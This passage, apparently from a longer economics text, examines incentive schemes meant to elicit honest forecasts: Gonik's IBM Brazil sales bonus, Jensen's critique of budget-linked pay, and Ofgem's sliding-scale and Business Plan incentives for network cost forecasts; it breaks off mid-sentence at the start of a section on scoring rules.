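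Jacob Gonik wrote in 1978 that managers want a sales bonus to reward total sales, reward effort even in tough territories, and provide fresh information for planning. A plain commission rewards sales, but it underpays hard work in tough territories and gives the company no forecast. Gonik designed a bonus for IBM's Brazilian operations that was meant to do all three.

### The IBM Brazil bonus

The company first sets an objective for each territory, and the salesperson then forecasts sales. The final bonus depends on the forecast and on actual sales, both measured as a percentage of the objective. Chen's version uses the same formula as the Soviet bonus of 1971. The salesperson earns β for each percentage point of the forecast, plus α for each point sold beyond the forecast, or minus γ for each point short of it.

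The grid below uses made-up rates of $10 for α, $20 for β and $30 for γ.

| Actual sales | Forecast 50% | Forecast 100% | Forecast 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of objective | $1,000 | $500 | $0 |
| 100% of objective | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 150% of objective | $2,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 |

Suppose a salesperson is going to sell 100% of her objective. If she forecasts this honestly, she earns $2,000. If she forecasts 50%, she earns $20 for each of the first 50 percentage points but only $10 for each of the rest, for a total of $1,500. If she forecasts 150%, she starts with $3,000 and loses $30 for each of the 50 points she falls short, which leaves $1,500. As with the Soviet bonus, she can't gain by turning customers away to make a low forecast come true.

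The objective allows the company to pay for effort in a poor territory. Someone who sells 40 machines against an objective of 40 earns as much as someone who sells 200 against an objective of 200. But salespeople can bargain over the objective, just as Soviet managers could try to talk down the tentative target. A salesperson who can sell 100 machines earns $2,000 if her objective is 100. If she persuades her manager to set it at 80, she can forecast and sell 125% of it and earn $2,500.

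Chen reports that Gonik said the scheme worked in Brazil, but gives no figures for forecasts or sales before and after it. This is weak evidence, because Gonik designed and introduced the scheme himself. Business schools nevertheless often teach versions of the story in accounting and marketing courses.

### Cautious salespeople forecast low

The grid assumes that the salesperson knows what she will sell. If she is unsure, she does best at these rates by forecasting the median of her possible sales, or a lower figure if she is cautious, as under the Soviet bonus.

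Chen's model makes it possible to work out how much lower. Sales vary around their expected level in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a number r measures how much the salesperson dislikes risk. When β is halfway between α and γ, as in the grid, the equations in the model simplify to

best forecast = expected sales − rβσ²

A salesperson who would pay about $10 to avoid a coin toss for $100 has an r of about 0.002. If she expects to sell 100% of her objective and σ is 10 points, the forecast that is best for her is 96%. If σ is 20 points, it's 84%, because doubling σ quadruples the gap between her forecast and what she expects to sell.

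In the model, salespeople lower their forecasts by the same amount in good and poor markets, and the company knows both r and σ, so it can add that amount back. A real company doesn't know r, so, like the Soviet planners, it can't tell whether a forecast of 84% comes from a cautious person in a normal territory or a bold person in a poor one.

### When the forecast sets production

Chen compared Gonik's scheme with a menu of contracts in a setting where the forecast has a clear use. A firm sells one product through one salesperson and must decide how much to make before it knows how much customers will buy. If it makes too much, it sells the surplus at a loss. If it makes too little, it pays extra for an emergency production run. Sales depend on three things:

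sales = effort + market condition + luck

The market is either good or poor, and the salesperson finds out which before choosing a contract. The firm sees only total sales. An effort of *a* adds *a* units to sales and costs the salesperson a²/2. Each unit sold earns the firm 1 before it pays the salesperson. If the firm could observe everything, it would ask for an effort of 1, where one more unit of sales costs the salesperson what it earns the firm.

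The menu consists of two contracts, each with its own salary and commission rate. The firm sets them so that the salesperson prefers one in a good market and the other in a poor market, and it learns which market it has from her choice. Chen also considered a single contract with one salary and one commission rate, from which the firm learns nothing about the market, and an ideal case in which the firm sees both the market and the salesperson's effort. He calculated the firm's highest possible profit under each of these arrangements in 81 numerical examples.

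| Comparison | Average difference in profit |
|---|---|
| Gonik's scheme over a single contract | 3.97% |
| Menu over Gonik's scheme | 4.27% |
| Ideal case over menu | 8.82% |

Gonik's scheme gets the firm about half of what it could gain by replacing a single contract with a menu. The other half does not come from a better forecast, because both schemes fully reveal the market condition and let the firm plan production equally well.

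The difference comes from effort. Under Gonik's scheme, a salesperson who works a little harder to sell one more unit can also raise her forecast by one unit, and she then earns exactly β more with no extra risk. She will keep working harder until the next unit costs her β in effort, whether the market is good or poor. The menu can set a different commission for each market. When both markets are equally likely, the best rates are

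good market: 1/(1 + rσ²)

poor market: (1 − D)/(1 + rσ²), or zero if D is more than 1

where D is the difference in sales between a good and a poor market for the same effort. If r is 1, σ is 0.5 and D is 0.5, the commission is 0.8 in a good market and 0.4 in a poor one.

The firm lowers the commission in the contract meant for a poor market because a salesperson in a good market could choose that contract and collect commission on sales that took no effort. The higher that commission is, the more the firm has to pay her to admit that the market is good.

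In all 81 examples, the two markets are equally likely and D is either 1 or 3, so the poor-market commission is always zero. The menu that beats Gonik's scheme therefore pays a flat salary in a poor market, and the salesperson makes no effort there. The firm earns more by giving up one of Gonik's aims, which was to reward hard work in tough areas. A company that wants to keep its salespeople working through a bad year might reasonably prefer Gonik's scheme even if it lowers profit by 4%. The menu's advantage also shrinks when the two markets are more alike.

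Gonik's scheme is also simpler to run. It needs one number for each new territory, the objective, while a menu needs a salary and a commission for every possible market condition. For 20 territories with five market conditions each, Gonik's scheme needs 20 objectives, while menus need 200 salaries and commissions. Chen also tried changing Gonik's formula so that pay for the forecast follows a curve, which gives salespeople different incentives in different markets. In preliminary calculations, this closed little of the gap.

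*Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* points out that neither scheme is necessarily the best possible. It considers salespeople who differ in how precisely they can forecast and how well they sell. It shows that under certain conditions a firm can get truthful reports and any level of effort it wants, while paying salespeople no more than they need to stay in the job. However, some of these contracts pay less as sales rise. The paper assumes that salespeople see no results until they have finished working. If they could watch the orders come in, they might stop selling once more sales would cut their pay. Gonik's scheme avoids this manipulation of the outcome.

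### Paying people to lie

Most companies agree a budget with each manager and pay a bonus for meeting it, rather than using Gonik's scheme or a menu. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen argued that they should stop doing this. He describes a common plan in which a manager receives only a fixed salary until reaching about 80% of the budget. The manager then also gets a bonus, which grows with performance up to a cap at around 120%.

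Such a plan encourages managers to ask for easy targets. At one large beverage company, a regional sales chief forecast far too little demand so that he could easily beat it. The company's operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of its main product during a holiday season. Senior managers know that their staff understate what they can do, so the senior managers overstate it in reply. Then nobody in the negotiation has a reason to give an accurate figure.

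Once the budget is agreed, the same plan gives managers reasons to change the results. A manager just below the 80% threshold can bring sales forward or put off spending. One who has no hope of reaching it loses nothing by making this year's results worse, for instance by writing off future costs now, so that next year's look better. A manager near the cap has a reason to delay further sales until next year. At a heavy equipment maker, managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in time for their bonuses, then finished assembling the machines in a warehouse there at great cost.

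A budget can look accurate even when its revenue and expense forecasts are wrong. Jensen describes a company whose plans and results over five years matched only on net income. Revenues and expenses were off by at least 10%. Revenues usually fell short, and managers cut spending, mostly on research and investment, until net income matched the plan.

Jensen's remedy is to keep budgets for planning but take them out of the pay formula, so that

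bonus = fixed amount + rate × performance

If the rate is 0.5%, an extra $1 million of profit adds $5,000 to the bonus whether the budget was $8 million or $12 million, so the manager gains nothing by bargaining for a low budget. Moving profit between years doesn't help either, apart from the interest earned by being paid sooner.

The line relating pay to performance has to be straight, because a manager can profit from any bend in it. Suppose a plan pays $10,000 for reaching 80% of budget, $12,000 for 100% and $20,000 for 120%. A manager who reaches 100% every year earns $12,000 a year, but one who alternates between 80% and 120% averages $15,000 for the same total performance.

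Straight-line pay removes a reason to lie, but unlike Gonik's scheme, it doesn't reward anyone for working out a good forecast. The manager earns the same whatever figure she gives, so other motives can influence her forecast. A salesperson on a straight commission loses money if stock runs out but pays nothing for stock left over, so she has a reason to forecast too much. Scheele notes in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* that sales and marketing staff often systematically forecast more than customers buy, and that incentives can be one of the reasons. Jensen's claim that top management would get unbiased forecasts is therefore too strong.

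### Do targets do more harm than good?

People often work harder when they have a target. In a review that Jensen quotes, the psychologist Edwin Locke reports that about 90% of more than 500 studies of goal setting at work found positive results. According to one survey in the review, goals improved performance in real organisations by an average of 16%. If targets raise performance from P to P*, but also lead to lying and manipulation that reduce it by G, a company should keep them only if P* − G is greater than P. Studies of goal setting measure P and P* but usually not G, which is hard to observe in a short laboratory task.

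Jensen guesses that G is usually the larger effect, and suggests that removing the incentive to manipulate results could sometimes raise productivity by 50–100%. His best evidence is a 1952 study by Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded his own and his colleagues' output. Roy estimated that the shop could produce 33% to 150% more if the workers stopped holding back. The study was careful, but it covered a single shop where workers held back physical output they could easily control, so it's a poor basis for estimating what budgets cost a modern company. Jensen himself says he knows of no good overall estimate.

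Removing cash rewards for meeting a goal may not be enough to stop people from lying. Jensen cites an experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma in which participants reported their own performance. When participants narrowly missed the goal, those offered a cash reward for reaching it lied in 48% of cases, and those given a goal but no reward lied in 34.8%. Those told simply to do their best lied in 14.8% of similar cases. Much of the problem could therefore remain at a company that adopts straight-line pay but still praises or promotes people for meeting their budgets, which is why Jensen also wants budgets kept out of promotion decisions.

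Straight-line pay also gives people a reason to exaggerate results, since every extra unit they claim earns them money. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, show that theory alone can't settle whether it leads to more cheating than a target bonus. Suppose one worker gets $10 for finding at least ten words in a puzzle, and another gets $1 per word. If each has found nine, one false word earns the first worker $10 and the second only $1. But if each has found three, the first must invent seven words to gain anything, while the second can still earn $1 by inventing one. The answer depends on how guilty people feel about small and large lies.

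They tested this with an anagram game over seven rounds. Some participants had a target, some earned a fixed amount per word, and others competed in a tournament for a bonus. The number of correct words was about the same under all three kinds of pay. Participants with a target claimed significantly more false words than either other group, cheated in more rounds, and were more likely to cheat at least once. They were also more likely to cheat when close to the target.

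This supports Jensen's view of cheating and gives no sign that targets raised output. But Cadsby and colleagues left out monitoring and punishment to study guilt. Most companies have auditors, who may find it harder to catch a small lie that just reaches a target than a large exaggeration under straight-line pay. The experiment also tested false reports of results, so it can't show whether straight-line pay would have made forecasts more honest.

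A company that accepts the argument may still find straight-line pay hard to maintain. Employees with mortgages want a minimum income, and senior managers dislike seeing a subordinate earn more than they do, so companies add floors and caps, and pay no longer follows a straight line. Jensen suggests paying bonuses out over about three years, so that a bad year can reduce the unpaid balance instead of the salary. Companies also tend to reset the line after a good year, which again causes a ratchet effect. Jensen recommends setting the line several years ahead with a formula that ignores results, but admits that this is hard and that no perfect solution exists.

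### Moving orders across the deadline

The easiest result for a salesperson to change is often the date of a sale. Bringing a real order forward by two weeks may need only a discount and a phone call. Jensen watched the top managers of a durable goods manufacturer struggle to reach their bonus targets. In September they announced a 10% price rise effective 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the end of the year. By November they were clearly going to miss the targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. This fits the theory that managers who are sure to miss a target make the year look as bad as possible, although the loss alone doesn't prove that they did so.

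In January 2001 Chrysler introduced a plan that gave dealers a strong reason to shift sales between months. Dealers who sold 75% or less of a monthly target got nothing. Above that, the plan paid $150 per vehicle, rising to $250 for dealers who reached the target and $500 for those who beat it by more than 10%. Suppose a dealer has a target of 100 vehicles a month and the rate applies to every vehicle sold that month.

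| Dealer's plan | April sales | May sales | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells steadily | 95 | 95 | $28,500 |
| Delays 25 sales | 70 | 120 | $60,000 |
| Delays 25 sales and loses five of them | 70 | 115 | $57,500 |

The dealer doubles the bonus by making customers wait, even if some of them buy from another company. In April 2001, Chrysler's sales fell by 18%, compared with 10% for the whole industry. Jensen is confident that dealers were delaying sales until May. Chrysler's chief executive said, slightly differently, that dealers who feared missing the target had ordered fewer vehicles. Under both explanations, the bonus caused the drop, but it isn't possible to tell from the sales figures how many purchases dealers merely postponed. In May, Chrysler gave dealers two more months to make up for a missed target.

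The Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech software company, went much further. It booked 90% of its revenue for one quarter of 2000 in 30 deals signed in the last nine days, and later had to cancel 21 of them because the customers couldn't pay. Investigators found that the unit had invented about 70% of its sales between September 1999 and June 2000. Jensen notes that one executive earned $25 million in sales bonuses before the company fired him. Sales can also surge before a deadline without manipulation, because salespeople may work harder when a bonus is within reach and some customers have their own budgets to spend by the end of the quarter.

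Gonik's scheme also has a timing problem, though a milder one. Suppose a salesperson paid under the earlier grid forecasts 100% of her objective for each of two months, but orders arrive at 80% in the first month and 120% in the second. She earns $1,400 and then $2,200, a total of $3,600. If she persuades some customers to sign a few weeks early, so that both months come out at 100%, she earns $4,000. This probably does the company little harm, but it makes her forecasts look more accurate than they were.

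The most direct solution is to drop quotas. Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra studied the sales records of every salesperson at a Fortune 500 contact lens maker and built a model to estimate how much manipulation was costing the company. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), they found that removing quotas would raise profit. The company introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009, which raised revenue by 9%. The same change may not work elsewhere, because removing quotas could reduce sales at a company where they mainly encourage effort.

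Another option is to keep quotas but measure sales over shorter periods. Chung and Narayandas (2017), in *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, tested this at a Swedish electronics chain whose commission rate depended on average sales per hour. A salesperson who averaged $150 an hour earned 0.27% of all her sales, and one who averaged $250 or more earned 2%. Over a 180-hour month, the first would earn $73 in commission and the second at least $900. In May 2015, most stores switched from monthly to daily averages, while five kept the monthly system for comparison.

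Weaker salespeople sold more under the daily system. They had previously tended to give up in the last days of a month that had started badly, but now they could start again every morning. Stronger salespeople sometimes gave up for the rest of the day after a bad morning. Customers returned fewer goods, so salespeople don't seem to have pushed people into purchases they later regretted. However, salespeople concentrated on cheap items and sold fewer high-margin products, which hurt profits. The comparison group had only 26 salespeople, and the one-month test was too short to show whether staff would have learned to move sales from one day to the next. Jensen warns that moving sales between periods gets easier as the periods get shorter.

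*Sales-force incentives and inventory management* (Chen, 2000) proposes avoiding fixed deadlines by judging salespeople on their sales over a moving window, with its length based on how long the firm needs to make the product. Under a 90-day window, an order counts for 90 days whether it is signed on 31 December or 2 January. This is meant to give salespeople a reason to keep sales steady, which makes production easier to plan. In the paper's numerical examples, the firm does better with this system than with annual quotas.

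## Utility regulators and company cost forecasts since 2004

Local electricity networks have no competitors, so regulators limit what they can charge. Every few years, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, sets price controls that limit how much each of the 14 local network companies may collect from customers. It must first estimate what each company will need to spend on cables, substations and repairs. The company knows more about this than Ofgem. It also decides what to spend once the control begins, and keeps some of the difference if it spends less than Ofgem allowed. A company that expects to spend £100m therefore has a reason to ask for £110m. AI developers also make forecasts and then decide what to build.

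By 2004 Ofgem had good reason to be suspicious of the electricity distribution companies' forecasts. Frontier Economics' *Output 2* (2014), a report for New Zealand's network companies, says that the British companies had spent nearly 12% less than their allowances in the first three years of the price control then in force. According to Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004), their investment forecasts for 2005 to 2010 were 49% above their spending in the previous five years, even after some companies had reduced their initial requests.

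### Letting companies choose their contract

Ofgem's answer drew on a 1993 book by Laffont and Tirole that applied menus of contracts, like those in the factory and sales examples, to regulated companies.

Suppose a regulator oversees two companies and can't tell them apart. One will spend £90m if it makes no effort to save, and the other £110m. Either can cut its spending by £10m, but the extra work costs its managers the equivalent of £4m. The regulator has three options:

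1. **Pay both companies the same fixed price.** The price must be at least £104m, or the high-cost company can't survive. Both companies cut their spending, but the low-cost one makes a profit of £20m, and customers pay £208m in total.
2. **Reimburse whatever each company spends.** Neither makes an undeserved profit, but neither has a reason to save. Customers pay £200m.
3. **Let each company choose between reimbursement and a fixed price of £85m.** The low-cost company takes the fixed price, which leaves it £1m better off. The high-cost company would lose £19m at that price, so it chooses reimbursement. Customers pay £195m, and the regulator has learned which company is which.

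The regulator has to know roughly what costs are possible, because at a fixed price of £83m both companies would choose reimbursement. The high-cost company also has no reason to save. Laffont and Tirole showed that a regulator can do better with contracts between these extremes, under which the company and its customers share any difference between the allowance and actual spending. A company that expects low costs accepts a low allowance in return for a large share of any savings, while one that expects high costs takes a higher allowance and a smaller share. The consultancy Oxera describes the British schemes as a version of this approach with a continuous range of contracts.

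### The grid of 2004

Ofgem applied the idea to investment spending in the price control that began in April 2005, and called it a sliding scale. The economist Paul Joskow called it the most direct and extensive use of Laffont and Tirole's menu he had seen, in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (2014).

Ofgem first had engineering consultants, PB Power, estimate what each company needed to spend. It then expressed the company's own forecast as a percentage of that estimate. If the estimate is £100m, the forecast determines three things:

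- **The allowance** is £105m for a forecast of £100m, and rises by 25p for each extra £1 of forecast.
- **The sharing rate** is the fraction of any underspend that the company keeps, and of any overspend that it pays for. It starts at 40% and falls by half a percentage point for each extra £1m of forecast.
- **The extra income** is £2.5m for a forecast of £100m. It shrinks as the forecast rises, and turns into a penalty at about £125m.

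The company's gain or loss, on top of its normal return, is

payoff = sharing rate × (allowance − actual spending) + extra income

The table takes one row of Ofgem's grid, for a company that will actually spend £100m. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Forecast | Allowance | Sharing rate | Share of underspend | Extra income | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
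| 120 | 110 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | 3.0 | −2.4 | 0.6 |

Without the extra income, the company would gain £1m by inflating its forecast to £120m, but with it, the company loses £0.9m by doing so. A company that will spend £120m also does worse by forecasting too little, since it loses £2.4m if it forecasts £120m and £3.5m if it forecasts £100m.

### Why the honest forecast pays best

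Let f be the forecast, c actual spending, A the allowance, s the sharing rate and I the extra income. The payoff is then s(A − c) + I. If the company raises its forecast by £1m, its allowance rises by £0.25m, and it keeps a fraction s of that. Its sharing rate also falls by 0.005, which costs it 0.005(A − c). Finally, its extra income changes by some amount, I′, which Ofgem can choose. An honest forecast is best if these effects cancel out when f equals c:

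0.25s − 0.005(A − f) + I′ = 0

At a forecast of 100, s is 0.4 and A is 105, so I′ must be −0.075. At a forecast of 120, s is 0.3 and A is 110, so I′ must be −0.125. The extra income therefore has to fall faster as the forecast rises. In Ofgem's grid it drops by 1.9 between forecasts of 100 and 120, and by 3.0 between 120 and 140.

Adding up these changes over all forecasts gives, apart from small rounding differences,

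payoff = V − 0.0025(f − c)²

where V is what the company would earn from an honest forecast of c. The second term has the same form as the penalty for misreporting in the quadratic score, but here a company can't gain by making a gloomy forecast come true. If it has forecast £120m but can do the work for £100m, it earns £3.6m by saving the money, and loses £2.4m by spending the full £120m.

For a given forecast, each extra £1m of spending costs the company the same amount. A risk-neutral company that is unsure of its costs therefore does best by forecasting the average of its possible costs. That average is more useful for planning than the quantile that Soviet planners got from their bonus formula.

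The 0.0025 comes entirely from how fast the sharing rate falls. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) shows that the regulator could have given every company the same allowance whatever its forecast and produced the same payoffs by adjusting the extra income. Raising the allowance with the forecast only made the scheme harder to understand.

The penalty for lying is small. A forecast 10% too high costs a company 0.25% of the regulator's estimate, so other considerations can easily outweigh it. Frontier Economics gives the example of a company that thinks it is equally likely to spend £100m or £120m, under the grid that Ofgem used from 2010. If it forecasts the average, £110m, it will gain £2.25m or lose £6.75m. If it forecasts £120m, it will gain £1.5m or lose £6.5m. The higher forecast costs the company £0.25m on average but narrows the gap between the two outcomes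 by £1m, which a cautious company might think worthwhile.

Companies could also change their results without becoming more efficient. Ofgem's first grid covered investment but not operating costs such as routine maintenance, and the two were hard to tell apart. Joskow points out that companies could gain by reclassifying costs, or by postponing work such as tree trimming and then using the worse service to argue for a bigger allowance next time. Ofgem said it could take back savings that came from cutting service, but Joskow notes that this meant judging cases one by one. For the control that began in 2010, Ofgem brought many operating costs into the scheme and renamed it the Information Quality Incentive (IQI).

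### What companies forecast and what they spent

Company forecasts moved much closer to Ofgem's estimates after the first round. For 2005 to 2010, the highest forecast was about 35% above Ofgem's estimate. For the next price control, the largest gap was about 12%, and two companies forecast less than Ofgem did. Frontier Economics says that companies and Ofgem regarded the scheme as a "qualified success" and companies put more effort into their forecasts.

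This doesn't show that the forecasts became more honest. By the second round, companies had seen how Ofgem estimated costs and may have been better at predicting its figure. Many also kept spending well below their allowances. The largest underspend in the first control was 18%, and several companies underspent by more than that in the first year of the second control, the only year for which Frontier had data. In the first control, companies had tended to underspend early and overspend later, which suggests they postponed some work.

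The penalty for an inaccurate forecast was practically the same in both grids, because the sharing rate fell equally fast in each. Frontier also suggests that the second grid gave companies a stronger reason to be accurate, because a company that would spend £100m but forecast £110m lost £0.25m under it, compared with £0.2m under the first. Nearly all of that difference is due to rounding.

Ofgem then moved to longer price controls under a system called RIIO, whose first round, RIIO-1, lasted eight years. *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which the consultancy CEPA wrote for Ofgem, found that all but four of the electricity and gas network companies expected to spend less than their allowances. Some of the causes had little to do with dishonest forecasts. Gas distribution companies expected to underspend by about £2.1 billion, two thirds of it on replacing old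 iron pipes. The safety regulator had given them more freedom over how to do that work, but Ofgem had based their allowances on the older, costlier approach.

In electricity distribution, companies expected to earn an average of 1.0 percentage point of extra return on equity by underspending, and another 1.6 points from a scheme that rewarded them for reducing power cuts. Three companies expected to lose money by overspending, while the three owned by UK Power Networks expected to gain between 2.9 and 3.4 points by underspending.

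Among the five company groups that went through Ofgem's full review, UK Power Networks submitted the highest forecast relative to the regulator's estimate, at 13.4% above it. The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015), a ruling by Britain's competition authority, contains the figures. The forecast brought the group an immediate penalty of £31.5m. If the group went on to spend exactly what Ofgem had estimated, its share of the underspend would outweigh the penalty and leave it with an overall gain of £75m, or 1.2% of the estimate. An honest forecast of the same spending would have earned it 1.7%. Exaggerating by 13.4% would therefore have cost the group only about £30m over eight years, on spending of around £6 billion. These figures don't prove that the group exaggerated, because it may have found savings after submitting its forecast.

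CEPA couldn't fully separate real efficiency from forecasting errors and companies' superior information. But CEPA also found, in the scheme's favour, that service had generally improved while companies underspent, and that Ofgem could use the lower costs to set tighter allowances in future. *Optimal sliding scale regulation* gives the scheme some theoretical support. It compared a sliding scale with a simplified price cap, using data from electricity distribution in England and Wales, and found that society would gain significantly from the sliding scale.

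Letting companies keep a smaller share of large savings, to limit what they earn by underspending, can leave customers paying more, as an example from CEPA shows. Suppose a company has an allowance of £10m a year and discovers in the second year that it can do the work for £8m. If it keeps 60% of all savings, it cuts its spending at once. If it keeps 60% of the first 10% saved but only 20% of anything beyond that, it does best to spend £9m a year until the price control ends and £8.1m a year in the next one, because Ofgem resets its allowance to whatever it last spent (the ratchet effect). Under the second rule, customers pay £211.6m over 45 years in present-value terms, instead of £205.3m.

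### Changing the terms after the forecasts are in

The 2015 ruling concerned Ofgem's decision to make the IQI more generous after companies had submitted their final forecasts. Ofgem had planned to base its estimates of efficient costs on the best-performing quarter of companies, and a company that matched Ofgem's estimate would earn its normal return with no bonus. Ofgem later cut its estimates because it decided that companies could save more by using smart-grid technology and would face lower price rises than they had forecast. The cut left no company in the full review in line for a reward. Ofgem then raised the break-even point from 100% to 102.9% of its estimate, which reduced penalties by about £290m at customers' expense.

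British Gas, which pays the network companies to carry its electricity, appealed. It argued that a reward announced after companies had submitted their forecasts couldn't improve those forecasts, and that companies would expect the same leniency next time. Ofgem replied that it had promised to reward relatively good forecasts, and that companies would make less effort in future if it changed the standard and then paid nobody.

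The CMA accepted that Ofgem was entitled to make an adjustment but found that the adjustment was too large. A cut-off consistent with rewarding the top quarter would have had four of the 14 companies below it, but Ofgem chose a cut-off with six below it. Ofgem didn't object when the CMA reached this view provisionally.

Moving the break-even point adds the same amount to every payoff, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. But companies may trust the published terms less once they have seen the regulator rewrite them, even in their favour. According to Frontier Economics, publishing the final grid early gives companies clear incentives, but waiting until the forecasts are in lets the regulator make sure that profits look reasonable. British regulators had usually waited until then.

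### When the forecast influences the benchmark

The proof that a company does best by forecasting honestly assumes that its forecast doesn't affect the regulator's own estimate. That estimate needs to be a *reference forecast*, one made independently of the company that the regulator can use to judge the company's forecast. In practice, Ofgem based its estimates partly on what companies told it.

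The table shows what can happen under the 2004 grid to a company that will spend £100m. Amounts are again in millions of pounds.

| Company's forecast | Regulator's estimate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 110 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 110 | 102 | 5.2 |
| 110 at first, then 102 | 102 | 5.4 |

A company that exaggerates its forecast by £10m gains if this raises the regulator's own estimate by more than about £0.6m, or 6p for every £1 added to the forecast. It gains more if it can revise its forecast after the regulator has settled on an estimate, a strategy that Frontier Economics warned about.

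Company forecasts seem to have strongly influenced Ofgem's own estimates, at least collectively. In the British Gas case, the companies told the CMA that they had cut £743m from their plans between two rounds of submissions, and that this had led Ofgem to lower its estimate by £625m. They were defending the scheme by arguing that customers benefited when companies revealed savings. But their argument also implies that Ofgem's estimate had been too high while their forecasts were too high. Because Ofgem compared 14 companies, no single company could have moved the estimate by 84p for every £1 it changed its own forecast, but a company needed only a small fraction of that influence to profit from exaggerating.

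The problem was worse in transmission, the high-voltage part of the system, where there were few companies to compare. CEPA notes that Ofgem assessed costs there by reviewing the projects the companies themselves had proposed. CEPA lists three conditions for the IQI to work as intended: the regulator's estimate is independent, companies are indifferent to risk, and the return Ofgem allows them equals their true cost of raising money. It thought some or all companies might not meet these conditions.

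A regulator could protect its estimate by calculating it from a fixed statistical formula and ignoring company forecasts. Frontier opposes going that far because companies know things the regulator doesn't, and a regulator that ignores a well-supported forecast may set the wrong allowance. It may even reward a company whose poor forecast happens to match the regulator's estimate. Frontier suggests instead that a regulator should start from an independent estimate, let companies argue for changes with evidence such as outside audits, and then forbid them to revise their forecasts. This would prevent a company from persuading the regulator to raise its estimate and then lowering its own forecast to match. A company could still exaggerate its original forecast if it can find evidence to support the higher figure.

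### Why Ofgem gave up the menu

By 2018 Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, had abandoned its own menu. In a case brought by Bristol Water, the CMA had concluded that the menu would do little to make forecasts more accurate. CEPA points out that Ofwat's menu differed from Ofgem's because companies chose their sharing rate after Ofwat had set their allowances, so the ruling isn't strong evidence against Ofgem's design.

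Ofwat's replacement gave companies a larger share of their savings the lower their forecasts were, with no extra income to balance this. Suppose Ofwat's estimate is £100m and a company expects to spend £90m. It earns £6.0m if it forecasts £90m, but £6.5m if it forecasts £80m. Companies therefore do best to forecast as low as they can, whatever they expect to spend. Ofwat thought that boards would be reluctant to approve an unrealistic plan because they wouldn't want to be seen to overspend. CEPA wasn't convinced, and warned that very low forecasts could make it harder for Ofwat to set sensible allowances.

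Ofgem's own figures gave it a reason to reconsider. More than halfway through most of the RIIO-1 controls, the forecasts companies had submitted were systematically higher than what they now expected to spend, by as much as 23% for one group. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap could be real efficiency, but thought companies might also have forecast more than they expected to need. It also showed that an exaggerated forecast cost a company little. Under the incentive grid for gas distribution, a company that forecast £105m and then spent £85m would earn £12.1m, only £0.3m less than if it had forecast £85m.

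Ofgem put three options to the industry at a workshop in September 2018. One was to keep the IQI but make the sharing rate fall twice as fast as in the 2004 grid, from 80% for a very low forecast to 20% for a very high one. The cost of the same exaggeration would rise to £2m, but companies with low forecasts would bear most of the cost of any bad luck, and those with high forecasts would have little reason to save. Another option was Ofwat's scheme.

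The last option was to set the sharing rate according to how well Ofgem could estimate a company's costs without relying on the company. For example, if Ofgem could independently estimate £600m of a £1 billion plan, the company might keep 50% of savings on that part and nothing on the rest, for an overall rate of 30%. This option limits what companies can earn from knowing more than the regulator, but it does not try to get them to reveal what they know. It also weakens their incentive to save where the regulator knows least.

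### The Business Plan Incentive and regional forecasts

Ofgem dropped the IQI for its next round of controls, RIIO-2, which began in 2021 for transmission and gas distribution. It adopted a version of the last option instead, letting companies keep a larger share of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate with confidence. It also introduced a Business Plan Incentive, which could raise or lower a company's income by up to 2% of its planned spending.

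Ofgem had outlined such an incentive at the 2018 workshop. Ofgem would first check that a plan was complete, then grade its costs against the regulator's own estimate and its quality, including its ambition and how well it dealt with uncertainty. Companies with good plans would compete for shares of a fixed pot of money, while those with poor plans would pay a penalty whatever the others did. The Business Plan Incentive continues in the RIIO-3 controls for transmission and gas distribution, which began in April 2026, and Ofgem still assesses completeness, costs and quality.

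Under this approach, a company does best to submit whatever it thinks Ofgem will find low enough and well enough justified, whereas under the IQI its most profitable forecast was its true expectation. For work that many companies do, such as replacing standard equipment, Ofgem can compare prices, so a company has little to gain by asking for too much. For an unusual project with no good comparison, the company may still justify a high figure, though it keeps less of the money if the project costs less than expected. After 15 years of trying to reward honest forecasts, Ofgem has in effect gone back to judging the evidence behind them.

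Ofgem has also looked for ways to depend less on forecasts. If nobody knows how many homes will need a new connection, Ofgem can pay the company a set amount for each connection it makes. The company then gains nothing by overstating the number, although it can still gain by overstating the cost of each. If input prices are uncertain, Ofgem can link the allowance to a published price index.

Forecasting demand is a particular problem for local electricity networks. The CMA noted in 2015 that electric vehicles and heat pumps would drive much of the companies' future investment, but that their number, timing and location were very uncertain. A company that assumes rapid growth can justify a larger allowance, and keeps part of the unspent money if growth is slow. For the next electricity distribution price control, due to start in April 2028, Ofgem plans to have companies base their forecasts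 on regional demand pathways from the National Energy System Operator, a public body that owns no local networks.

This would give Ofgem a reference forecast for the part of a company's plan that is easiest to exaggerate and hardest to check. It should also be harder for a company to influence than Ofgem's cost estimates were, because many of the facts about housing, transport and heating come from councils and other outsiders. But the pathways won't show how worn out a company's cables are or what it will cost to replace them. The network companies also have to supply some of the information about local demand, so the operator will need to check whether their figures are biased towards more investment.

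## Scoring rules for forecasters who control the outcome, 2009 to 2012

Under Ofgem's 2004 grid, an honest forecast paid best, and a company could never gain by wasting money to make a high forecast come true. The quadratic score in the software example also rewards honesty, but it pays a team to make its own project fail. Shi and colleagues worked out which scoring rules avoid this. They call a rule *principal-aligned* if the reporter never gains by making the outcome worse for the principal. The principal in their setting makes no decision that depends on the forecast. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) says this principal "merely observes a state of the world and makes payments".

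### The slope of the honest score

Suppose the principal wants some yes/no event to happen, such as a project finishing on time. Let G(p) be the score an honest forecaster expects when the chance of success is p. Once she has made a particular forecast, her expected score is

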